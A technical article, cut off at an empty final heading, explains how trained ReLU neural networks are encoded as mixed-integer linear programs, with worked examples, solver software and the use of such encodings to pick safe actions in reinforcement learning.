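# Optimising over a trained neural network with mixed-integer linear programming: encoding, safety constraints and limits of scale

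## What it means to optimise over a trained network

Optimising over a trained neural network means finding the input that gives the network's highest (or lowest) output among those that a set of constraints allows. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its weights and biases. During training, the data stay fixed while an algorithm adjusts these numbers until the function's outputs match a set of examples. Fang and Serra (2026), in *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks*, point out that optimisation over the finished network reverses this by varying the inputs while the weights stay fixed. Their test case is a firm that divides an advertising budget among eight channels. A network learns from past records to predict revenue from a spending plan, and an optimisation solver then looks for the affordable plan with the highest predicted revenue.

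Every neuron multiplies weights by the outputs of the layer before it. During training, both factors are unknown from the second layer onwards, and a product of two unknowns is not linear. Once the weights are fixed, the product is linear in the remaining unknowns, so the tools of linear optimisation apply. Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, give this nonlinearity as the reason their formulation does not suit training. They also doubt that a provably best fit to the training data is worth having, since it tends to overfit. That concern does not apply to a network that is already trained, because the aim is to find its most extreme input.

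In general form the problem is

$$\max_x \; c\cdot x + f(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad Ax \le b, \quad x_j \text{ integer for some } j.$$

Here $x$ is the list of decisions, $f$ is the trained network, $c\cdot x$ collects any gains and costs simple enough to write down directly, and $Ax \le b$ holds the linear constraints. In the advertising case, these constraints keep total spending within the budget and use variables that must be 0 or 1 to select exactly one social media platform. The network may take only some of the decisions as inputs, and it may also take quantities that the decision-maker does not control, such as a competitor's budget, which enter as constants.

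The network can also appear in a constraint, $f(x) \le d$, for example when $f$ predicts the use of a resource and $d$ is the amount available. If the network underestimates consumption, the solver can accept a plan that breaks the real limit, whereas overestimating a plan's value in the objective leads to a disappointing result. When the network appears only in the objective, any $x$ that satisfies $Ax \le b$ gives a complete solution, because running the network forward supplies the remaining values. Fischetti and Jo stress how unusual this is, since in many integer problems even one feasible solution is hard to find. Limiting the network's output removes this advantage, because an $x$ that satisfies $Ax \le b$ may still violate $f(x) \le d$.

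### The network as a function

The networks in question are mostly feedforward ReLU networks. The input $x = h^0$ passes through hidden layers $1,\dots,L$ in order, and layer $l$ computes

$$g^l = W^l h^{l-1} + b^l, \qquad h^l = \max(0, g^l),$$

where $W^l$ and $b^l$ hold the layer's weights and biases and the maximum applies to each neuron separately. The value $g$ is the neuron's pre-activation. The function $\max(0,g)$ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU: it passes positive values and sets negative ones to zero. A neuron is active when its pre-activation is positive. The output layer takes one last weighted sum, $f(x) = W^{L+1}h^L + b^{L+1}$, without the maximum.

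The ReLUs make $f$ piecewise linear. The set of inputs that share a pattern of active and inactive neurons is called a linear region, and within each region the output is an affine function of the input (a linear function plus a constant). Without the ReLUs, the layers would reduce to a single affine function, no more expressive than a linear regression.

A very small network is enough to show all of this. Let $x$ be a single decision between 0 and 4, and let one hidden layer hold four neurons:

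$$h_1 = \max(0,x),\quad h_2=\max(0,x-1),\quad h_3=\max(0,x-2),\quad h_4=\max(0,x-3),$$

$$f(x) = h_1 - 2h_2 + 3h_3 - 4h_4.$$

The output rises from 0 to 1 at $x=1$, falls to 0 at $x=2$, rises to 2 at $x=3$ and returns to 0 at $x=4$. The best decision is therefore $x=3$, with value 2. A constraint can move the best decision a long way. If $x \le 2.4$, the best decision is $x=1$, because $f(2.4)$ is only 0.8.

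Four neurons have $2^4 = 16$ possible activity patterns, but only four occur here, one for each straight piece of the graph. With one input, a sketch of the graph is enough to find the optimum, but a network with dozens of inputs and hundreds of neurons can't be sketched and can have far too many linear regions to check one at a time.

### Mixed-integer linear programs and branch and bound

A linear program maximises a linear function of continuous variables under linear constraints, and solvers handle very large ones quickly. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) also requires some of the variables to be integers, often just 0 or 1. This makes the problem hard in general, but it lets a MILP represent a ReLU network exactly. Each neuron needs a few linear constraints and one binary variable that records whether the neuron is active. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017) proved this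 for networks whose inputs have finite limits, in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*. An off-the-shelf solver can then take the whole decision problem, including the network.

The solver starts from the LP relaxation, the linear program that remains when the binary variables may take any value between 0 and 1. Every solution to the original problem still satisfies the relaxed constraints, so the relaxation's optimum is an upper bound on the true one. For the small network above, the relaxation under the standard encoding has its optimum at $x=3$ with value 3.5, but the network's actual output there is 2. The excess comes from the third neuron, whose binary variable takes the value 0.75. This allows the neuron to output 1.5 instead of 1, and the output layer multiplies the extra 0.5 by three.

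Branch and bound closes the distance between 3.5 and 2. The solver keeps two numbers throughout:

- the value of the incumbent, which is the best genuine solution found so far;
- the bound, a value that no solution can exceed.

The optimality gap is the difference between the bound and the incumbent's value, which solvers usually report as a percentage of the incumbent's value. In the example, running the real network at $x=3$ gives an incumbent of 2 straight away. The bound is 3.5, so the gap is 1.5, or 75%.

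Next the solver picks a binary variable with a fractional value, here the third neuron's, and splits the problem in two. In one branch the neuron is inactive, so $x$ cannot exceed 2, and the relaxation's optimum falls to 1. No solution in that branch can beat the incumbent, so the solver discards it. In the other branch the neuron is active, its output must equal $x-2$, and the relaxation's optimum is 2, which equals the incumbent. No branches remain, the bound has fallen to 2, and the gap is zero. On a larger problem the solver would keep splitting, and in the worst case the number of branches doubles with every neuron.

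At that point the solver has proved that the incumbent is optimal. The branches together cover every allowed input, and the bound on each branch rules out a better solution there, up to the solver's numerical tolerance. The solver had already found the incumbent before branching, and the remaining work only proved that it was optimal. In large problems, this proof can take most of the time. The proof applies only to $f$, so $x=3$ is still the network's proven optimum even if the network's prediction there is wrong.

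A solver that runs out of time returns its current incumbent and bound. If it stopped before the first split in the example, it would return a decision worth 2 and a guarantee that no decision is worth more than 3.5. Fischetti and Jo's early experiments show how wide this gap can be. They computed the smallest change to an image of a handwritten digit that makes a network misread it in a prescribed way, with a limit of 300 seconds per run on a notebook computer. For a network with 24 hidden neurons, their basic model reached a proven optimum in all 100 runs, in about one second on average. For a network with 70 hidden neurons, it did so in 7% of the runs, and the average gap at the end was 71.8%. An altered image from an unfinished run still makes the network misread the digit, but a much smaller change might have done the same.

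A zero gap is not always necessary. Fang and Serra let their solver stop once the gap was within 1%, or after 1,000 seconds. Sometimes only the sign of the optimum matters. For example, to check whether any small change to an image can push a wrong label above the right one, the solver maximises the wrong label's score minus the right label's score over all the small changes. Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2025), in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, note that the solver can stop as soon as it has determined the sign. An upper bound below zero proves that no such change exists, and an incumbent with a value above zero is an example of one.

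### Reasons for optimising over a network

In that image problem the network itself is the object of study, but more often, Huchette and colleagues explain, it is a proxy for something else. Sometimes nobody has a formula for the quantity that matters, only records of past cases. Fang and Serra's list of applications includes the palatability of a diet and the chance that a student accepts a scholarship. In other cases the formula exists but is too hard for a solver to handle. For example, engineers can evaluate the equations of alternating-current power flow at many points, train a network on the results, and put the network into the planning problem in place of the equations. A trained model used in this way is called a surrogate. The substitution helps only if the network is easier to optimise than what it replaces, which is one reason the networks in this field are small.

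Optimising over a network is also useful in reinforcement learning, where the network often learns a Q-function, an estimate of the long-run reward of taking a given action in a given state. With five possible actions, one can evaluate all five and take the best. When an action is a vector of continuous quantities, or a combination of many choices under shared limits, evaluating every action is impractical, so choosing one requires optimising over the network.

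### Gradient ascent as the cheap alternative

There is a much faster way to look for a good input. The procedure that computes gradients for training can just as well compute the gradient of the output with respect to the input, and one can then climb:

$$x \leftarrow P\big(x + \gamma \nabla f(x)\big),$$

where $\gamma$ is the step size and $P$ moves the point back to the nearest allowed one. When the constraints are only lower and upper limits on each input, $P$ costs next to nothing.

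On the small network, a climb with small steps from $x=0.5$, or from any other start below 2, ends up hovering around $x=1$, where the value is 1, half the maximum. Nothing in the procedure indicates that a better point exists. *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks* (Tong, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a further difficulty specific to ReLU networks. The gradient of a smooth function shrinks near a peak, so its size indicates progress. But a ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant inside each linear region and jumps at the borders, where the peaks lie. The gradient's size is therefore a poor guide to how close a peak is.

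Fischetti and Jo wanted to find the input image that most strongly activates a given hidden neuron, but their preliminary gradient method often found no meaningful image with any activation above zero. This is probably because an inactive ReLU has a flat output, which gives the method no direction to follow. On the network with 24 hidden neurons, the MILP solved each of these problems to proven optimality within a second.

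Gradient ascent is still useful. A point it finds can serve as the solver's first incumbent, a combination that Fischetti and Jo recommend, and some form of local search may be the only option for networks too large for branch and bound. But gradient ascent alone gives no bound on how much better another point might be.

### Origins and names

The idea first appeared in constraint programming, a family of methods that solve discrete problems by backtracking and logical inference. *Neuron Constraints to Model Complex Real-World Problems* (Bartolini, Lombardi and colleagues, 2011) introduced a constraint that represents a single neuron, so that a trained network could become part of a larger model. *A New Propagator for Two-Layer Neural Networks in Empirical Model Learning* (Lombardi and Gualandi, 2013) strengthened the inference for whole two-layer networks and tested it on assigning jobs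 to processor cores without overheating them. Work with mixed-integer programming followed in 2017. Say and colleagues used it to plan with learned models of how a system changes state. Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess, in *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* (2017), and, separately, Lomuscio and Maganti used it to verify the behaviour of trained networks. The general formulations of Fischetti and Jo and of Serra and colleagues were published in 2018. The two groups developed similar models independently, Serra's to count linear regions, and Fang and Serra's tutorial still builds on both.

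The subject has no settled name. Many papers in mathematical optimisation since 2023 call it constraint learning, a term that in constraint programming also covers learning the whole model of a problem from data. Lombardi and colleagues proposed "empirical model learning". Engineers tend to call it surrogate modelling or surrogate optimisation, terms that also cover surrogates other than neural networks.

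## Writing the network as linear constraints and binary variables

The weighted sums $g^l = W^l h^{l-1} + b^l$ can be written directly as linear equalities, one per neuron, with one more for the output $y$. Only $\max(0,g)$ requires binary variables. Networks are often trained on rescaled inputs, for instance with the mean subtracted and the result divided by the standard deviation. This rescaling is also affine and adds one equality per input, but a modeller who omits it will optimise the wrong function.

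The encoding adds a binary variable $z$ to select one of the two straight pieces of the ReLU's graph, because linear constraints on $g$ and $h$ alone can't describe $h=\max(0,g)$. Linear constraints always define a convex set, which contains the midpoint of any two of its points. The points $(g,h)=(-1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ both lie on the ReLU's graph, but their midpoint $(0,\,0.5)$ does not.

### Four inequalities per neuron

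Suppose that $L \le g \le U$ for every allowed input, with $L$ negative and $U$ positive. (From here on $L$ is a neuron's lower bound, and $D$ is the number of hidden layers.) Then $h=\max(0,g)$ is equivalent to

$$h \ge g,\qquad h \ge 0,\qquad h \le g - L(1-z),\qquad h \le Uz,\qquad z\in\{0,1\}.$$

When $z=1$, the constraint $h \le g - L(1-z)$ becomes $h \le g$. Since $h \ge g$ also holds, $h$ must equal $g$, and $h \ge 0$ limits this case to inputs with $g \ge 0$. The constraint $h \le Uz$ becomes $h \le U$, which is true anyway.

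With $z=0$, the constraint $h \le Uz$ becomes $h \le 0$, so $h$ must be zero, and $h \ge g$ limits this case to inputs with $g \le 0$. The remaining constraint becomes $0 \le g - L$, which again always holds. If $g=0$, either value of $z$ gives $h=0$.

The two inequalities that contain $z$ are big-M constraints. Each has a constant just large enough to make it redundant at one of the two values of $z$. The constants come from the pre-activation bounds, which are finite only if the network's inputs have finite limits. When $L \ge 0$, the neuron is always active and the equality $h=g$ replaces all four inequalities. When $U \le 0$, the neuron is always inactive and $h=0$. Neurons of either kind are called stable and need no binary variable. The earlier four-neuron network has one stable neuron, $\max(0,x)$ with $x$ between 0 and 4.

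Fang and Serra use an equivalent form that splits the pre-activation into a positive part $h$ and a negative part $s$:

$$g = h - s,\qquad h \ge 0,\quad s \ge 0,\qquad h \le Uz,\qquad s \le -L(1-z).$$

Substituting $s = h-g$ gives back the four inequalities, so the two forms have the same solutions and the same LP relaxation. The split form makes the logic easier to see, because all that $z$ does is stop $h$ and $s$ from both being positive. Many solvers accept that logic directly, as indicator constraints:

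$$z=0 \;\Rightarrow\; h \le 0, \qquad\qquad z=1 \;\Rightarrow\; s \le 0 .$$

Fischetti and Jo wrote their model with indicator constraints, which spare the modeller from choosing big-M constants. Bounds still matter, however. Aftabi, Moradi and Mahroo (2024) explain in *Feed-Forward Neural Networks as a Mixed-Integer Program* that the solver converts these constraints internally into big-M inequalities when it can compute finite limits.

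### How large the problem becomes

Take a network with $n_0$ inputs, $D$ hidden layers of $n$ neurons each and one output. If no neuron is stable, the encoding has

- $nD$ binary variables,
- $2nD + n_0 + 1$ continuous variables (a $g$ and an $h$ for each neuron, the inputs and the output),
- $nD + 1$ equalities and $4nD$ inequalities.

The equalities contain $n_0 n + (D-1)n^2 + n$ weights in total. The largest networks in Fang and Serra's advertising study had 16 inputs and two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each. Before any pruning (removing weights), encoding one takes 2,000 binary variables and 1,017,000 weights. Doubling the width doubles the number of binary variables and nearly quadruples the number of weights.

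Some decision problems evaluate the same model several times, and each evaluation needs its own copy of the variables and constraints. *PySCIPOpt-ML* (Turner, 2025), the manual of a package for embedding trained models, gives the example of a winemaker who blends grapes from 35 vineyards into five wines to maximise their average predicted quality. The problem contains five copies of the quality predictor, one per wine. The predictor is an ensemble of decision trees, but a neural network would also need one copy per wine.

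### A worked example

A controller sets two power levels, $a_1$ and $a_2$, each between 0 and 1. A trained network with two hidden neurons estimates the value of each combination:

$$h_1=\max(0,\;a_1+a_2-1.5),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\;a_1-a_2),\qquad y = 3h_1+h_2 .$$

The sum $a_1+a_2$ lies between 0 and 2, so the pre-activation $g_1$ lies between $-1.5$ and $0.5$. The difference $g_2=a_1-a_2$ lies between $-1$ and $1$. With these bounds, the complete MILP is

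$$
\begin{aligned}
\max\;\; & 3h_1+h_2\\
\text{subject to}\;\; & 0\le a_1\le 1,\quad 0\le a_2\le 1,\\
& g_1=a_1+a_2-1.5,\qquad g_2=a_1-a_2,\\
& h_1\ge g_1,\quad h_1\ge 0,\quad h_1\le g_1+1.5(1-z_1),\quad h_1\le 0.5\,z_1,\\
& h_2\ge g_2,\quad h_2\ge 0,\quad h_2\le g_2+(1-z_2),\quad h_2\le z_2,\\
& z_1,z_2\in\{0,1\}.
\end{aligned}
$$

With only two binary variables, one can solve the problem by hand. Each choice of $z_1$ and $z_2$ leaves a small linear program over one region of the square of actions:

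| $z_1$ | $z_2$ | Actions in the region | $y$ in the region | Best action | Best $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $a_1+a_2\ge1.5$, $a_1\ge a_2$ | $4a_1+2a_2-4.5$ | $(1,1)$ | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | $a_1+a_2\ge1.5$, $a_1\le a_2$ | $3a_1+3a_2-4.5$ | $(1,1)$ | 1.5 |
| 0 | 1 | $a_1+a_2\le1.5$, $a_1\ge a_2$ | $a_1-a_2$ | $(1,0)$ | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | $a_1+a_2\le1.5$, $a_1\le a_2$ | $0$ | any | 0 |

The optimum is $y=1.5$ at $(1,1)$, where $h_1=0.5$ and $h_2=0$. It appears in two rows because $g_2$ is zero there, which means $z_2$ can be either 0 or 1.

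Now suppose that the two devices share a circuit and their total power must not exceed 1.2. This safety limit adds one linear constraint, $a_1+a_2\le1.2$, and leaves the rest of the problem unchanged. It keeps $g_1$ at or below $-0.3$, so neuron 1 cannot be active, which rules out both rows with $z_1=1$. The best remaining action is $(1,0)$, with $y=1$. The limit reduces the best predicted value by a third, and the new optimum uses a total power of 1, which is below the limit.

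### Constants that are too small or too large

A big-M constant that is too small excludes legitimate inputs from the problem. Aftabi and colleagues write both big-M constraints with a single constant $M$ in place of $-L$ and $U$. This is valid if $M$ is the larger of the two, but one of the procedures they describe sets $M=U$. For neuron 1 of the example, that gives $M=0.5$, so when $z_1=0$ the constraint $h_1\le g_1+M(1-z_1)$ becomes $0\le a_1+a_2-1$, which excludes every action with a total below 1. If the safety limit were 0.9 instead of 1.2, the solver would report that no safe action exists. Keeping $L$ and $U$ separate avoids this error.

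A constant that is too large is still mathematically valid, but solvers work with tolerances, and the default in the open-source solver SCIP is $10^{-6}$. If $U$ is a million, the solver accepts $z = 10^{-6}$ as zero, while $h\le Uz$ still lets the neuron output 1. Turner reports that the big-M form fails completely once the constants are large enough.

PySCIPOpt-ML therefore uses a different encoding by default. It declares $h$ and $s$ a special ordered set of type 1 (SOS1), so at most one of them can be nonzero. This encoding needs no constants or explicit binary variables, because the solver can branch directly on which variable is zero. Turner expects it to be slower than big-M on well-scaled networks, where he describes big-M with carefully tightened bounds as the state of the art.

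### When no binary variables are needed

Suppose that the network in the example predicts a cost, so that the aim is to make $y=3h_1+h_2$ as small as possible. One can then delete $z_1$, $z_2$ and all the big-M constraints and keep only

$$h_1\ge g_1,\quad h_1\ge0,\quad h_2\ge g_2,\quad h_2\ge0 .$$

The remaining problem is an ordinary linear program. Its constraints allow each $h$ to be larger than $\max(0,g)$, but any excess in $h_1$ adds three times its size to the objective, and any excess in $h_2$ adds its own size. Minimising the objective therefore makes each $h$ equal to $\max(0,g)$, which is the ReLU's output.

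The answer is less obvious when $a_1$ is fixed at 1. The constraints become $h_1\ge a_2-0.5$ and $h_2\ge1-a_2$, with both variables nonnegative. Raising $a_2$ from 0 to 0.5 lowers $h_2$ while $h_1$ can stay at 0. Beyond 0.5, each further unit of $a_2$ lowers $y$ by one through $h_2$ but raises it by three through $h_1$. The minimum is therefore $y=0.5$ at $a_2=0.5$, which matches the network's real output there.

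The argument fails when increasing $h$ improves the objective. If one maximises $y$ under the same reduced constraints, $h_1$ and $h_2$ have no upper bound, so the linear program is unbounded. In a network with one hidden layer, only neurons with negative output weights need a binary variable when minimising, and only those with positive output weights need one when maximising.

The earlier four-neuron network, with output $h_1-2h_2+3h_3-4h_4$, illustrates the maximisation case. Neurons 2 and 4 have negative weights, so maximising the output already makes $h_2$ and $h_4$ as small as the constraints allow. Neuron 1 is stable, so only neuron 3 needs a binary variable. This is why splitting once on neuron 3 was enough to finish the search.

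In a deeper network, checking the sign of the output weight is not enough, because an excess in an early layer also passes through the weights that follow. If one of those is negative, inflating an early $h$ can lower a later pre-activation and so reduce the objective, in which case the solver will inflate it. For minimisation, the argument still holds if the output weights and all weights between hidden layers are nonnegative. The input weights and the biases may have any sign. The network is then a convex function of its inputs, a property that input-convex networks have by design. *MathOptAI.jl v1.0 is released* (Dowson, Kof and Parker, 2026) describes a ReLU option for such networks that uses only the two inequalities $h\ge0$ and $h\ge g$.

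Constraints on the output also affect whether binary variables are needed. An upper limit $y\le d$ is safe without them when all the relevant weights are nonnegative, because if inflated values of $h$ satisfy it, the true, smaller values do too. A lower limit is not safe without them. If the problem requires $y\ge0.8$, the solver can choose the action $(0,0)$ and set $h_2=0.8$, although the network's output there is zero. An equality constraint on $y$ is unsafe for the same reason.

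### Other layers and activation functions

The leaky ReLU returns $g$ when $g$ is positive and $\varepsilon g$ otherwise, where $\varepsilon$ is a small fixed slope. With the split $g=h-s$, its output is $h-\varepsilon s$, so it needs one binary variable, as a ReLU does. The parametric ReLU learns its slope during training, but the slope is fixed once the network is trained, so the same formula applies. Huchette and colleagues include the hard tanh, which cuts $g$ off at $-1$ and $1$, in their list of piecewise-linear activations. It is a combination of two ReLUs, $-1+\max(0,g+1)-\max(0,g-1)$, and takes two binary variables.

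Max pooling replaces a group of neuron outputs by the largest of them, and a maxout neuron takes the largest of several weighted sums. For $m=\max(u_1,\dots,u_k)$ with bounds $L_i\le u_i\le U_i$, the encoding that Aftabi and colleagues collect from earlier work uses one binary variable $\delta_i$ per input:

$$m\ge u_i,\qquad m\le u_i+(U_{\max}-L_i)(1-\delta_i)\quad\text{for every } i,\qquad \sum_i\delta_i=1,$$

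where $U_{\max}$ is the largest of the upper bounds. Exactly one $\delta_i$ equals 1. For that input $m=u_i$, and the constraints $m\ge u_j$ ensure that no other input is larger. For all the others the upper limit on $m$ is harmless. Average pooling is a weighted sum and needs no binary variables at all.

A convolutional layer, common in image networks, applies a small set of weights called a filter at every position in the image. In the MILP each position is a separate neuron. A 3 by 3 filter, with nine weights and a bias, fits into a 28 by 28 pixel image at $26\times26=676$ positions, so it produces 676 neurons and, if a ReLU follows, up to 676 binary variables. With 32 filters the layer has 21,632 neurons and up to as many binary variables. Max pooling over 2 by 2 blocks would add another 21,632 binary variables, one for each value that enters a block. Fang and Serra warn that the compact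 description of such networks can hide how large the MILP will be. The same holds for graph convolutional networks, which apply a filter to the neighbourhood of every node in a graph.

Residual networks contain skip connections, which carry a neuron's output past one or more layers. These connections are easy to encode because an equality can include variables from any earlier layer.

### A sigmoid or softmax at the output

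Networks that predict a probability usually end in the sigmoid function, $\sigma(g)=1/(1+e^{-g})$, which is not piecewise linear. But it increases with $g$, so the input with the highest $g$ also has the highest probability. If the probability is the whole objective, one can leave out the sigmoid and maximise $g$.

A limit on the probability also translates exactly. For $d$ between 0 and 1,

$$\sigma(g)\le d \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad g\le \ln d-\ln(1-d).$$

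To keep a predicted risk at or below 5%, for instance, one requires $g\le-2.94$. (Fang and Serra's tutorial prints this inequality the wrong way round.)

Replacing the probability $\sigma(g)$ with $g$ is not valid when the objective includes other terms. Raising $g$ from 4 to 6 increases the probability by only about 0.016, which is not worth an extra cost of 0.1. If the objective used $g$ instead, the same step would add 2 and outweigh the cost. The substitution also fails for sums of probabilities, so a university that wants to maximise the expected number of students who accept a scholarship can't maximise the sum of the students' $g$ values instead.

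The softmax function turns several outputs into probabilities that add up to 1 by dividing each $e^{g_i}$ by the sum of these exponentials. It preserves the order of the outputs, so comparing two classes requires only $g_i$ and $g_j$. Limits on the ratio of two probabilities are also linear in the outputs. For example, class $j$ is at most a tenth as likely as class $i$ exactly when $g_j-g_i\le\ln 0.1$. With three or more classes, a limit on the probability of a single class involves a sum of exponentials and has no such linear form.

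### Functions with no exact linear encoding

Many recent networks use smooth activation functions such as GELU, which multiplies $g$ by the standard normal distribution function at $g$, and SiLU, which multiplies $g$ by $\sigma(g)$. No MILP with finitely many binary variables can represent these functions exactly, because their graphs are curved. Fixing the values of the binary variables leaves only linear constraints, which define a set with flat sides. With $k$ binary variables there are at most $2^k$ such sets, so any function they describe has a graph made of finitely many flat pieces.

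Attention, the central layer type in transformers, introduces products of variables. Each output is a weighted average whose weights the layer computes from its input. It first takes products of two vectors that both depend on the input, so fixing the trained weights does not make the calculation linear, and then applies a softmax to those products. Transformers also contain layer normalisation, which divides by the spread of the layer's own inputs. *Predictors*, the list of layers that the embedding package MathOptAI.jl supports, classifies GELU, softmax and layer normalisation as nonlinear.

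A curve can be approximated by straight pieces. According to Gurobi's *Mixed Integer Formulations*, versions of the Gurobi solver before 11 handled the logistic function this way, with a default error of at most 0.01. The solver's proof of optimality then applies to the approximation, not the original network. Version 11 introduced direct treatment of nonlinear functions, which avoids the approximation but turns the problem into a mixed-integer nonlinear program. In a support thread, *Replacing a sigmoid output with a Gurobi-friendly bounded activation*, a respondent writes that a model with sigmoid or tanh layers can be built, but that it is uncertain how large a model Gurobi could solve.

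The restriction matters little for many applications. Fang and Serra point out that smooth activations are used mainly in large generative models, not in the small networks that serve as surrogates.

### Software that writes the constraints

Several packages generate the encoding automatically. The user supplies an optimisation model, a trained network and the variables that serve as its inputs. The package adds the necessary variables and constraints and gives access to the output variables, which the user can place in the objective or in further constraints. OMLT extends the Python modelling language Pyomo, Gurobi Machine Learning works with the commercial solver Gurobi, PySCIPOpt-ML works with SCIP, and MathOptAI.jl extends the Julia modelling language JuMP. Gurobi's *Supported Regression models* lists the limits of the Gurobi package, which is the most restrictive of the four.

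| Package | Version | Sources of networks | Treatment of ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMLT | 1.2.2 | Keras, ONNX | MILP or nonlinear formulations |
| Gurobi Machine Learning | 1.5.6 (development) | scikit-learn, Keras, PyTorch, ONNX | Gurobi's built-in maximum constraint |
| PySCIPOpt-ML | 1.4.1 | scikit-learn, Keras, PyTorch, ONNX | SOS1 by default, big-M on request |
| MathOptAI.jl | 1.0 | Flux, Lux, PyTorch | nonlinear, big-M or SOS1 |

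Gurobi Machine Learning accepts only sequential networks with dense layers and ReLUs. Its ONNX import does not support skip connections, although they are easy to encode by hand. PySCIPOpt-ML also accepts sigmoid, tanh, softmax and softplus layers, which make the problem nonlinear. For classification, it drops the final activation and sets the output for the highest-scoring class to 1, except in networks imported through ONNX. If the top two scores differ by less than the solver's tolerance, SCIP may pick either class.

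MathOptAI.jl reached version 1.0 in August 2026 and can embed a network in three ways. By default it gives every layer its own variables and constraints. This is the form that can yield a MILP, but the user has to select a big-M or SOS1 version of the ReLU, because the plain version is a nonlinear constraint. The package can also write the whole network as a single nonlinear expression, or treat it as a "gray box", where the solver receives only the network's outputs and derivatives. Dowson and colleagues recommend the gray box for very large networks, which can then run on a graphics processor. But without the network's algebra, the solver has no LP relaxation and can't prove that its answer is the best.

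None of these tools can determine sensible limits on the inputs. Turner's manual states that the big-M option requires these limits and advises making them tight, since this often reduces solving times drastically. In its introductory example, the training data lie between $-10$ and 10, and the input variables have the same limits.

PySCIPOpt-ML and Gurobi's package can compare the solver's output value with the trained network's prediction at the same input. The examples in Turner's manual raise an error if the two differ by more than 0.001. This check catches numerical errors at the solution, but not a big-M constant that is too small, because such a constant excludes some valid inputs and leaves the outputs for the rest correct. To find such a mistake, one can fix the inputs at a sample of allowed points and confirm that the solver reports each one as feasible.

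## Choosing actions by a learned value under hard constraints

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. At each step the controller observes a state $s$ and takes an action $a$, then receives a reward $r$ and observes a new state $s'$. Q-learning estimates the Q-function $Q(s,a)$, the long-run reward of action $a$ in state $s$, on the assumption that the best actions follow. Later rewards count for less, through a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1. A neural network that represents this function is a Q-network, and training moves its output $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

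$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),$$

which adds the estimated value of the best next action to the reward just received. After training, the controller takes the action with the highest $Q(s,a)$ in its current state.

Every training target and every decision therefore requires maximising over actions. The usual Q-network has one output per action, which is impossible for continuous actions and impractical when there are too many possible combinations. For example, choosing 20 out of 100 patients to visit allows about $5.4\times10^{20}$ combinations (Xu, Wilder and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning with Combinatorial Actions for Coupled Restless Bandits*).

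In such problems the Q-network takes both the state and the action as inputs and has a single output. Finding the best action is then NP-hard for ReLU networks (Ryu, Chow and colleagues, *CAQL*, 2019), so no known method solves every case quickly.

Many algorithms avoid the maximisation by training a second network, the actor, which maps each state directly to an action. They use the Q-network only to train the actor. The actor responds almost instantly, but its action may be far from the one with the highest Q-value and may break a constraint.

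### From the Q-network to a decision

Using the MILP encoding, a controller can optimise over the Q-network itself each time it has to act:

1. Measure the current state and substitute it into the Q-network. The state inputs become constants, which merge into the biases of the first layer.
2. Encode the network with the action as its only unknown input, and make its output the objective.
3. Add the operating constraints on the action.
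4. Solve the MILP and carry out the action it returns.
5. Observe the next state and start again.

In the controller with two power levels, the state can enter through the first neuron's pre-activation. Suppose this is $a_1+a_2-1-0.5s$, where $s$ is a sensor reading. If $s=1$, the pre-activation is the earlier $a_1+a_2-1.5$, and the best action under the circuit limit $a_1+a_2\le1.2$ is $(1,0)$, with value 1. If the reading drops to 0 at the next step, the pre-activation becomes $a_1+a_2-1$, and the neuron can be active within the limit. The best allowed action becomes $(1,\,0.2)$, with value $3\times0.2+0.8=1.4$.

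Fixing the state makes the MILP easier to solve. The pre-activation bounds only have to hold for the actions allowed in that state, so they are tighter than bounds over all states, and so more neurons are stable. Ryu and colleagues likewise report that their MILPs solved faster when the action variables had smaller ranges.

Many operating rules also become simple once the state is known. If a generator ran at 200 kW in the last hour and can change by at most 100 kW per hour, its new output must lie between 100 and 300 kW. In *Optimal Energy System Scheduling Using A Constraint-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Hou, Vergara and colleagues (2023) impose such limits and a power balance, which requires supply to equal the measured load. Their method, MIP-DQN, follows the five steps above.

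### Penalties, projection and constraint layers

The most common alternative is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an action breaks a constraint. In the example, one could subtract $p\max(0,\,a_1+a_2-1.2)$ from the value. The forbidden action $(1,1)$ exceeds the limit by 0.8, so it remains the best choice as long as $1.5-0.8p>1$, or $p<0.625$. One can calculate a large enough $p$ here, but in reinforcement learning the network has to learn the effect of the penalty from samples, and an error in learning it can make a forbidden action look best again.

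Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, measured the trade-off on a simulated vehicle whose reference path partly lies outside its lane. With a low penalty, the vehicle stayed within its safety limits in 1.8% of episodes. A high penalty raised this to 100%, but the average sideways distance from the reference path rose from 0.53 to 1.11 metres. On a harder task with a quadrotor drone, the high penalty kept 99.9% of episodes safe, which is still not a guarantee. Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Constrained Q-learning*, note that very large penalties can also make neural network training unstable because they increase the variance of the reward.

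Projection replaces an action that breaks the constraints with the nearest one that satisfies them. If the allowed actions form a convex set, this is a small convex problem that needs no binary variables. But the nearest allowed action can have a low value, because projection depends only on distance. In the example, the best action without the limit is $(1,1)$, and projecting it onto $a_1+a_2\le1.2$ gives $(0.6,\,0.6)$. Both neurons are inactive there, so the value is 0, the lowest that this network can output. The MILP returns $(1,0)$, with value 1.

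A constraint layer builds the projection into the policy network, so that training takes the correction into account. Yun and colleagues use a layer that solves

$$\min_u\;\lVert u-\pi(s)\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad u\in K(s),$$

where $\pi(s)$ is the action that the network proposes and $K(s)$ is a convex set of safe actions. Gradients pass through this calculation during training, so the network can learn to propose actions that are still good after the correction. In the two-device example, it could learn to propose $(1,0)$, which the layer would leave unchanged. Their policies were safe in every test episode and needed less than a millisecond per decision. When the researchers removed the layer after training, no episode was safe, so the network had come to rely on the correction.

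For continuous actions with convex constraints, a constraint layer is much faster than a MILP. But it does not search for the action with the highest Q-value, and the quality of its policy depends on which local optimum training reaches. A MILP can also represent discrete choices, such as which 20 patients to visit, which a convex set cannot.

### Exact against approximate maximisation

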